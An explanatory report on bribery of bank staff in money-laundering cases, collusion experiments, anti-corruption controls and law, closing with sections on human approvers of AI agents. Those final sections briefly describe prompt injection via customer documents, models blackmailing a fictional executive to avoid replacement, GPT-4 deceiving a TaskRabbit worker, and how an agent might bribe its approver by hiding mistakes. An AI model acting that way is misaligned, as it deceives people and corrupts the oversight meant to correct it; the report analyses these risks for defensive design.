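*Corrupt Collaboration*, a 2015 study by Weisel and Shalvi, is the best-known experiment on joint dishonesty, though it doesn't involve bribes. Pairs of people in Germany rolled dice in private for 20 rounds. In each round, the first player reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling and reporting. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise, neither earned anything.

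The pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for people who played both roles alone. Honest reporting would produce a match about 16.7% of the time. Five of the 20 first players lied blatantly, reporting a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match in every round. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players reported a match every time.

Matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player received a fixed €1. That was still far more than honest play would produce, so some people lied only to help their partner. Even so, the drop gives banks good reason not to tie an approver's bonus to the accounts he approves.

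The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated the experiment in Britain, but *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that a later replication by other researchers found a smaller effect. In *Partisan Homogeneity Does Not Increase Collaborative Corruption*, Jankowski, Erlbruch and Tepe (2025) ran the game online with 597 pairs of American voters, who reported matches 41% of the time. Nobody played alone, so the study can't show whether working in pairs made people less honest. Pairs from the same political party cheated about as much as mixed pairs, which is a small reason to doubt that a bank could prevent collusion just by pairing people who have little in common.

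Limiting what the partners know may work better. In *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) studied joint cheating in which each partner could also betray the other. People cooperated better when everyone's actions were public, and betrayed each other more when they had less information.

Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when there was a monitor whose job was to report it, because participants expected the monitor to expose them.

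These experiments suggest that an approver who works outside the branch, doesn't know the banker, and examines the customer's documents independently offers much stronger protection than a colleague at the next desk. At Danske's Estonian branch, a committee approved new customers, but it allegedly included the head of the team that sold those customers shell companies.

An outside approver would cost a large bank relatively little. If the bank opened a million accounts a year and each check took ten minutes, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 to 100 full-time employees. The delay for customers might be a bigger problem than the cost, but the bank could open accounts immediately and hold back the debit cards until the second check was finished.

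### Random assignment, rotation and compulsory leave

A bribe is less useful to a launderer who can't choose which employee handles his business. Suppose a bank assigns alerts at random among 100 analysts, one of whom is corrupt. If a customer triggers ten alerts, there is only about a 10% chance that the corrupt analyst will see any of them. For this to work, the bank also has to stop analysts from picking up alerts that weren't assigned to them.

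Random assignment fails if everyone relies on the same bad information. NatWest's investigators repeatedly cleared Fowler Oldfield because they believed the relationship manager, so assigning the alerts differently would probably have changed little. Random assignment is also hard to use at the counter because customers choose which branch to visit.

Rotation, which moves employees between jobs or customers, has stronger experimental support than a second approver. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), a working paper that led to a 2004 article, compared fixed pairs of firms and officials with pairs that changed at random in each of 30 rounds. The firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose their earnings.

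The official then chose between an honest option, which paid each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. So a selfish official who expected no further bribes would take the bribe and still choose the honest option.

With fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round and officials chose the corrupt option 43.3% of the time. When the pairs kept changing, the average offer fell by 44% to 1.65 talers, and the share of corrupt choices fell by 67% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to reciprocate, because the firm could not reward them next time.

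Later experiments had broadly similar results. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that officials in both countries returned favors less often to strangers. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), by Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, found that rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but that officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

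Abbink's design is closer to random assignment than to rotation as banks would normally practice it. His pairs changed every round and the players were anonymous, whereas a banker who changes branches every three years has time to build a relationship with a launderer and can tell him where he has moved. Ayala worked in Florida and issued cards on accounts from New Jersey, so moving him would have made little difference unless TD had also restricted which accounts he could access.

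Rotation has drawbacks even when it works. Abbink points out that employees need more training and may need higher pay. A bank also loses some knowledge of its customers each time it moves staff. An honest banker who has known a shop for ten years is more likely than a new one to notice when it starts depositing ten times as much cash.

The Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance recommends compulsory leave of at least two consecutive weeks each year for bank employees in sensitive positions. During that time, somebody else has to do the job and may find anything the absent employee was hiding.

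Mandatory leave should work best against schemes that need constant attention. Some of TD's insiders dealt with launderers through their work email, so a colleague covering the inbox might have seen requests to unblock cards. Wilfredo Aquino usually handled about 30 of the network's checks every two weeks, worth roughly $1.6 million, and other staff would have had to handle them during a two-week leave. But tellers at many branches were already serving David, and some had reported him. Leave would have done nothing about Edwards, whose accounts kept running after she moved to London.

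### Checks on employees' accounts

A search of employees' own accounts would have found the bribes that some TD insiders took through Zelle, but not David's gift cards or anything paid in cash or into an account at another bank.

A broad search would also treat many honest people as suspects. Suppose ten of a bank's 11,000 branch employees are taking bribes, and a check catches half of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The check would flag five corrupt employees and about 110 honest ones. Many of the honest employees would have been flagged because a customer of the bank paid them for an ordinary reason, such as a neighbor buying their car or a friend splitting the rent.

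A fairer rule would flag only repeated payments from accounts the employee recently opened. The bank should also tell employees that it checks for such payments. A warning would push some bribes into cash, but it might deter people who, like Ayala, seem to have given little thought to getting caught.

### Sampling accounts and closed alerts

Checking a sample of employees' finished work is less intrusive because it tests the work rather than the person. If TD had rechecked a random 5% of new accounts, it would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^63) of picking at least one of the 63 that Nunez-Flores opened for bribes.

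The person doing the check would have to find the customer independently, because a call to the number on file could reach the launderer. If the bank treated one false account as an isolated mistake, it would still miss the other 62.

Random sampling is much less likely to catch an analyst who wrongly closes only a few alerts a year. A bank could improve its odds by sampling customers instead of alerts and rereading everything it holds on each one. It could also reread every file in which staff had closed several alerts or referrals. Fowler Oldfield would have stood out, with ten alerts and 11 referrals that NatWest had considered one at a time.

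Planting fake suspicious cases to see whether analysts catch them is a good way to find careless analysts. It works poorly for finding bribed ones, because they can handle every case properly except those of the customer who pays them.

### Reporting around the branch

Employees who suspect a colleague need to be able to report it to someone other than that colleague's manager. TD's internal referrals already went to a central team, so a corrupt assistant manager could not delete them, but the central team told branches to stop sending them.

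A bank could treat repeated referrals as a reason to act faster. For example, software could report any customer with five referrals in six months to someone outside the team that handles referrals, such as the internal auditors. David's network would then have been reported to people who had no backlog of referrals to reduce. This wouldn't have helped with the many transactions that tellers never reported.

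Reporting concerns to a bank's top management may not be enough either. Howard Wilkinson wrote directly to a member of Danske's Executive Board, and the bank still failed to investigate some of his most serious claims properly.

Employees in the United States can also report money laundering to the government. Under section 5323 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful money laundering case can receive 10 to 30% of the monetary penalties collected, if those penalties exceed $1 million. People convicted of a crime related to the case can't receive an award.

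These awards could be far larger than the bribes. If a tip led to a penalty like the $757 million TD owed the Treasury after FinCEN's credit, the whistleblower would receive at least $76 million, more than 1,300 times the value of all David's known gift cards. That looks like the generous reward for disclosure that Tirole's model calls for.

The incentive is weaker in practice because the employee may wait years for an uncertain payment and worry about losing their job in the meantime. A small scheme may also never produce a penalty of $1 million.

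### Legal duties on staff integrity

US law has few rules on how a bank should check for bribed staff. The program that the Bank Secrecy Act requires includes no separate test of employees' honesty. FinCEN's 2026 changes to ownership checks don't add one, because they concern customers.

A bank can still face legal trouble for ignoring the risk of staff bribery. In TD's plea agreement, the Department of Justice listed the bank's failure to "adequately address insider risk" among the faults in its anti-money-laundering program.

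The law is more specific about hiring. Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act generally bars people convicted of crimes involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working at an insured bank without the regulator's consent. The bar applies only after a conviction, and Edward Low had not been convicted when he moved from TD to the institution where he took another bribe.

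From July 10, 2027, Article 13 of EU Regulation 2024/1624 will require banks and other covered businesses to assess the skills, good repute, honesty and integrity of employees who do anti-money-laundering work. They must do this before the employee starts and repeat it regularly, with more thorough checks for riskier jobs.

Those employees must also tell the compliance officer about any close private or professional relationship with a customer, and the business must bar them from compliance work on that customer. If such a rule had applied to Edwards, it would have covered her husband's companies.

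However, the rule relies partly on employees to declare the relationship. Edwards was already supposed to declare her outside interests and didn't. A new employee who has no record and has not yet met a launderer may also pass an integrity assessment. The article will be more useful if banks check employees' declarations against the banks' own account records.

### TD's repairs since 2023

After the arrest of Nunez-Flores in October 2023, TD tightened its controls on opening accounts and issuing debit cards, according to the Department of Justice. It also reduced the amount customers could withdraw at cash machines in certain countries, including Colombia.

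The withdrawal limit is especially useful because it reduces what launderers can do with an account even if the banker who opened it is corrupt. The usefulness of the other changes depends more on details that prosecutors did not describe.

By the time it pleaded guilty in October 2024, TD had also added monitoring scenarios and strengthened its rules for naming the person conducting the transaction on currency transaction reports (CTRs). It had dismissed or otherwise penalized some of the employees involved, including anti-money-laundering executives. Prosecutors noted that the fixes to its controls were incomplete and not fully tested. They can extend the independent monitor's three-year term if they think TD needs longer.

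Regulators also capped the combined assets of TD's two US banking subsidiaries at $434 billion, their level on September 30, 2024, according to *TD US to sell up to $50bn of securities*. The cap stays until regulators are satisfied with the repairs, according to Governance Intelligence, and American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* reported that it was still in force in 2026. TD responded by shrinking its US assets by $48 billion, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*.

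An asset cap gives executives a strong reason to pay for better controls, because delaying them now limits the bank's growth, whereas delaying them under the old flat budget saved money. The cap does not directly stop a teller from taking gift cards.

TD spent $507 million on repairing its US anti-money-laundering controls in fiscal year 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561 million in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call*. It expects to spend another $350 million to $400 million in 2027.

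TD's list of achievements includes a new monitoring platform with more scenarios, stricter requirements for cash deposits, better procedures for taking on customers, and training tailored to employees' roles. The list doesn't include searches of employees' accounts or a second approver for debit cards. The bank may have introduced these without publicizing them, since describing a control in detail can help people evade it.

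In December 2026, the main remaining work was the customer-checking program and the reviews of past transactions. TD's chief executive, Raymond Chun, was confident that management would finish its planned repairs in 2027, according to Head Topics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts*. Internal auditors, the monitor and regulators would still have to decide whether the changes worked.

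TD also raised its cost-savings target that month, to $4 billion by fiscal year 2029, and plans to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve. Spending on repairs should fall as projects finish, and much of the saving is supposed to come from suppliers and automation. But TD's earlier troubles grew out of a budget that stayed flat while the bank expanded, so the monitor has good reason to watch whether spending on controls keeps up with the new branches.

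## What the bank cases suggest about people who approve AI actions

By late 2026 some banks had begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, to review alerts and check customers. At most of the banks that have described their arrangements, an employee must still approve the agent's conclusion before it takes effect. That employee is an approver, a person who must consent before an automated system acts. Most of the insiders at TD were not approvers, because they acted before the software had anything to flag. But their cases are some of the best evidence on what outsiders will pay the people an automated system relies on.

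### What banks let the agents decide

Starling, a British bank, seems to have gone furthest in automating how it handles money-laundering alerts. Its agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much of this work people review, so it is unclear whether anyone approves the agent's decisions.

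In 2024 the FCA fined Starling £29 million because the bank's controls had not kept pace with its growth from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. A fast agent could help a bank keep up with that growth, but Starling had also screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. An agent that investigates alerts can't help when the bank's systems don't raise them.

Amalgamated Bank in the United States is deploying an anti-money-laundering agent from the banking software company FIS that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent gathers evidence and recommends an outcome, but an analyst must confirm that outcome before the case closes. Sean Searby, the bank's operations chief, said that investigators remain accountable for the final decision, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

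Commerzbank in Germany describes a similar division of work. "AI augments our work, but all judgments remain with our team," its former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, said in a McKinsey report quoted in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. Incore Bank in Switzerland is testing how much of a customer check AI agents can do before a person makes the final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*.

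These statements show who signs, but not how carefully they check first. Figures on how often the analysts overrule the agent would be more useful, but none of the banks appears to have published any.

### What European law asks of an approver

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

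Neither article mentions the overseer's honesty. The closest thing to a safeguard against bribery is a rule on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule seems meant to catch mistakes, but it also means a briber would have to win over both people.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament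 Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Most anti-money-laundering systems will probably fall outside these rules anyway, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It makes an exception for detecting fraud, which the European Commission's draft guidelines don't extend to anti-money-laundering checks, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). That exception matters only for systems that assess creditworthiness.

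The law firm William Fry notes that an anti-money-laundering system can become high-risk if a bank also intends it for one of the listed kinds of evaluation. A single agent that checked customers for laundering and scored them for loans would probably count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that adding a human approver would not take the agent out of that category, because its purpose would be the same. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may still revise them.

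The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, will matter more to banks. Article 76 lets banks make decisions with AI but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept, refuse or keep a customer, or change how closely they check one. It doesn't mention closing an alert, so an AI agent may be able to do that alone, unless closing the alert counts as a decision to keep the customer.

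Customers will be able to ask for an explanation of these decisions and challenge them. This helps people the bank wrongly turns away, but it does nothing about corrupt approvals, because a launderer who gets an account has no reason to challenge the decision.

A person who rubber-stamps the agent's decision presumably doesn't provide meaningful intervention. But a bribed approver could easily meet the requirement by spending ten minutes on the file and writing down a plausible reason.

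### The argument that approvers become worth bribing

As a bank automates its checks, people make fewer decisions, and more money depends on each one. Neither the approver's salary nor the punishment for taking a bribe rises with the amount at stake. A corrupt approval also looks like an honest one, so the approver is unlikely to be caught. If this is right, launderers should be willing to pay approvers much larger bribes than they paid TD's tellers.

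The bank cases support parts of this argument, but how far it holds depends on what the approver controls.

### Fewer people, but perhaps not fewer decisions

Automation can reduce the number of people who make decisions without reducing the number of decisions. Amalgamated projects that its agent will cut the time an analyst spends on the first review of an alert by more than 90%. If that projection is right, an analyst who now reviews 20 alerts a day could review 200, and a tenth of the analysts could confirm the same number of cases.

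The number of human decisions might rise. In October 2026, US authorities imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties on Bank of America over money laundering and sanctions failures, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). FinCEN found that managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the bank's monitoring. When the bank finally lowered its alert thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need roughly 750 more staff.

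If doubling the work required 750 more people, about 750 were presumably doing it already. McKinsey says it has seen banks cut the human time spent on investigations by more than 40%. With a 40% cut, Bank of America could handle twice as many investigations with about 900 people instead of 1,500. That is still more people making decisions than before, and they would be looking at customers the old thresholds had missed.

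The premise fits the Bank of New York case much better, because one decision to grant payment software replaced thousands of later decisions about individual payments.

### What a bribed approval would be worth

That decision was worth far more to the Russian bankers than any one teller's help was to David. They paid Lucy Edwards, but are not known to have bribed anyone in the division that approved the software. A valuable approval therefore gives people a reason to bribe anyone who can influence it, and the approver may be harder to reach than the person who prepares the application.

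Closing a single alert is worth less, because the customer's next payment may raise another. The value of bribing an alert analyst therefore depends more on how many of the customer's alerts that analyst reviews. If a bank assigns a customer's ten alerts at random among 100 analysts, one bribed analyst has about a 10% chance of getting at least one. If AI agents let the bank manage with five analysts and one is bribed, the chance rises to about 89%.

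Even so, the bribed analyst would receive only two of the ten alerts on average, and any of the other four analysts could escalate the rest. The bribe would be worth much more to the launderer if the analyst could choose which alerts to take.

The briber would also benefit if the software learned from the bribed analyst's decisions, as NatWest's monitoring system learned from the investigators who cleared Fowler Oldfield. An AI agent that reads the outcomes of earlier alerts could have the same weakness, especially if the analyst wrote a convincing explanation for the clearance. One false clearance could then influence many later reviews. A bank could limit the damage by having a second person check each clearance before the agent relies on it.

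### Pay, punishment and small teams

Sentences for TD employees rose with the amount of money involved, but only slowly. Wilfredo Aquino processed about 17 times as much money as Leonardo Ayala was convicted of helping to launder, and his sentence was about twice as long. The legal maximum for bank bribery doesn't depend on how much money the employee helped move. So the bank cases support this premise fairly well.

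Pay is easier to change, especially for a small team. At a 2% chance of detection, offsetting a $6,000 bribe takes a wage premium of $294,000 per person. That would cost a bank about $1.5 million for five approvers, compared with more than $3 billion for 11,000 branch employees.

However, a more useful approver can expect a larger bribe. To offset a $1 million bribe at the same chance of detection, the bank would have to pay each approver a premium of $49 million. If it could raise the chance of detection to 50%, the premium would fall to $1 million, and at 90% it would be about $111,000. Watching approvers closely would therefore deter bribery far more effectively than paying them well, and close supervision is much more practical for five people than for 11,000.

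A small team is also less likely to include someone corrupt. If each person has a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one of five accepts is about 5%, compared with 63% for at least one of 100 employees. But larger bribes would raise each person's chance of accepting. If it rose to 10%, the chance that at least one of the five accepted would be about 41%.

The launderer would also have to find the approvers and approach them. That is harder than befriending a teller across a counter, though he might be able to identify an approver from an online profile.

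### Finding a corrupt approval in the logs

A corrupt decision can be very hard to tell from a careless one, as with the TD forms that left out David's name. An AI agent could make corrupt decisions easier to find because it adds a second opinion to the file. At Amalgamated, the system records the agent's recommendation, its reasoning and the analyst's decision. If the agent recommends escalating a launderer's alert, a bribed analyst has to overrule it on the record to close the case.

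Suppose the agent reviews 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are genuine, and recommends escalating 100, including 45 of the genuine ones. An honest approver with perfect judgement would close the 55 false alerts among those 100. If a launderer had paid the approver to close five genuine alerts as well, the approver would close 60, and one in 12 of those closures would be corrupt. A supervisor could reread all 60. In the earlier example, where an analyst worked without an agent, only one dismissal in 191 was corrupt.

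This advantage disappears if the agent also recommends closing the launderer's alert. An honest approver might then confirm the recommendation too, and nobody would have reason to look at the case again.

European banks will have to keep better records under the new anti-money-laundering regulation. Each time they assess a possible suspicion, they must record the information they considered and the result, even if they file no report. They must keep these records for five years after the customer relationship ends. But records help only if somebody uses them, and TD made little use of its records of Zelle payments to its own employees.

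### Deceiving the agent instead

A launderer who can fool the agent may not need to bribe the approver, just as the jewelry network at TD apparently operated without a bribe. Language models add another vulnerability, because a customer can hide instructions to the model in a document or payment message.

The chance of deceiving an AI agent also affects the price of a bribe. If an approver confirms nearly everything the agent proposes, a launderer only has to deceive the agent. A careless approver may therefore be less worth bribing than a careful one, but this doesn't make the bank any safer.

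Careful approvers can stop launderers from getting their money. A bank that trains its approvers to question the AI agent should therefore expect some launderers to consider bribing them, and should plan its supervision with that in mind.

### Losing the witnesses

Removing people from a process leaves fewer people to bribe, but also fewer who might notice something wrong. Tellers at TD and cash handlers at NatWest noticed things that no payment record would have shown, such as the musty smell of Fowler Oldfield's banknotes.

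This is a strong objection to replacing the staff who meet customers. It is a weaker objection to using AI agents to review alerts, where most of the savings come from replacing back-office analysts who work from the same records as the software. Back-office staff can still be useful witnesses, though TD made little use of what its own staff knew about David.

An AI agent might use employees' warnings better than some banks have. For example, it could have read all the alerts and referrals about Fowler Oldfield together, but it would still have needed employees at the cash centres to write the referrals.

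### Designing oversight around distrust

Research on human oversight of AI mostly concerns honest people who make mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They often follow bad recommendations and sometimes overrule good ones.

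Green argued that a human overseer can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and can take the blame when it fails. He wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to submit their evidence to democratic review. A bank could gather such evidence by giving its analysts test cases in which the agent's recommendation is wrong and measuring how often they catch the mistake, although a bribed analyst could pass this test.

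Johann Laux addresses motives more directly. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he noted that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. His principles include giving reasons for decisions, limiting how long overseers serve, and having several people decide together.

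The evidence on bribery supports some of these principles better than others. Changing partners reduced corruption in laboratory games, which gives some support to limiting approvers' terms. Having approvers decide together could backfire, as group decisions did in Schikora's game, unless they work independently.

Laux also distinguished overseers whose decision is part of the outcome from those who step in to correct it. An analyst at Amalgamated is the first kind, because the case can't close without the analyst's confirmation. If Starling had a supervisor who checked some of its agent's decisions afterward, that supervisor would be the second kind. A launderer would have to bribe the analyst to sign something but would only need the supervisor to do nothing, and a bribe for inaction is even harder to prove.

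Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argued that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. A bribed approver could meet every condition except the last.

Levitina (2024) argued that the rules should set standards for overseers' moral character as well as their competence and knowledge. The EU's coming integrity checks on bank employees who do anti-money-laundering work are close to what she proposed, but the AI Act has no equivalent for overseers.

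### The Coinbase support workers

Criminals have also bribed staff at companies other than banks. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data, including names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The breach affected about 69,000 customers, less than 1% of the exchange's typical monthly users.

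The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

These workers sold information, not approvals. They couldn't move customers' money, and the criminals still had to deceive each customer afterward. They acted more like Edward Low, who stole customer information at TD, than like Ayala, who unblocked cards.

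A bank can hold a suspicious approval for a day while somebody checks it, but it can't recover data that a worker has already copied. Coinbase had caught and dismissed some of the workers before it received the demand, but by then the data was gone.

The case is still relevant to approvers because it shows that criminals will seek out staff at a distant contractor if those staff have something useful. A bank that sends its alert reviews to a contractor would have to supervise people it didn't hire. But the case is weak evidence about how large a bribe an approver would demand.

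### Bribery by an AI system

In all these cases, people paid the bribes. An AI agent might in principle bribe its own approver if the approver were blocking its goal, but there seems to be no public evidence that this has happened.

There is some evidence of AI systems trying to influence people by means other than bribery. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that an AI agent had pressed a software maintainer, who refused. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. That was a simulation designed to leave the models few other options, and blackmail relies on a threat instead of a reward.

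An older test came closer to involving a payment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the model got a worker from the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker believed this was an ordinary job for a person, so the model deceived the worker rather than bribing them.

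To show that an AI agent had bribed an approver, investigators would need evidence that it offered something valuable in return for approval. They would also need logs showing that no person had told the agent to make the offer. Otherwise, it would be more likely that a launderer had used the agent to deliver his own offer.

An AI agent could bribe an approver without using money. For example, an agent that drafts an analyst's reports could offer to do more of the analyst's work or to hide an earlier mistake. A bank can limit opportunities for bribery by giving the agent no access to funds and no private channel to the approver. It could also assign approvers at random, so that neither the agent nor a launderer could choose who reviews a case.
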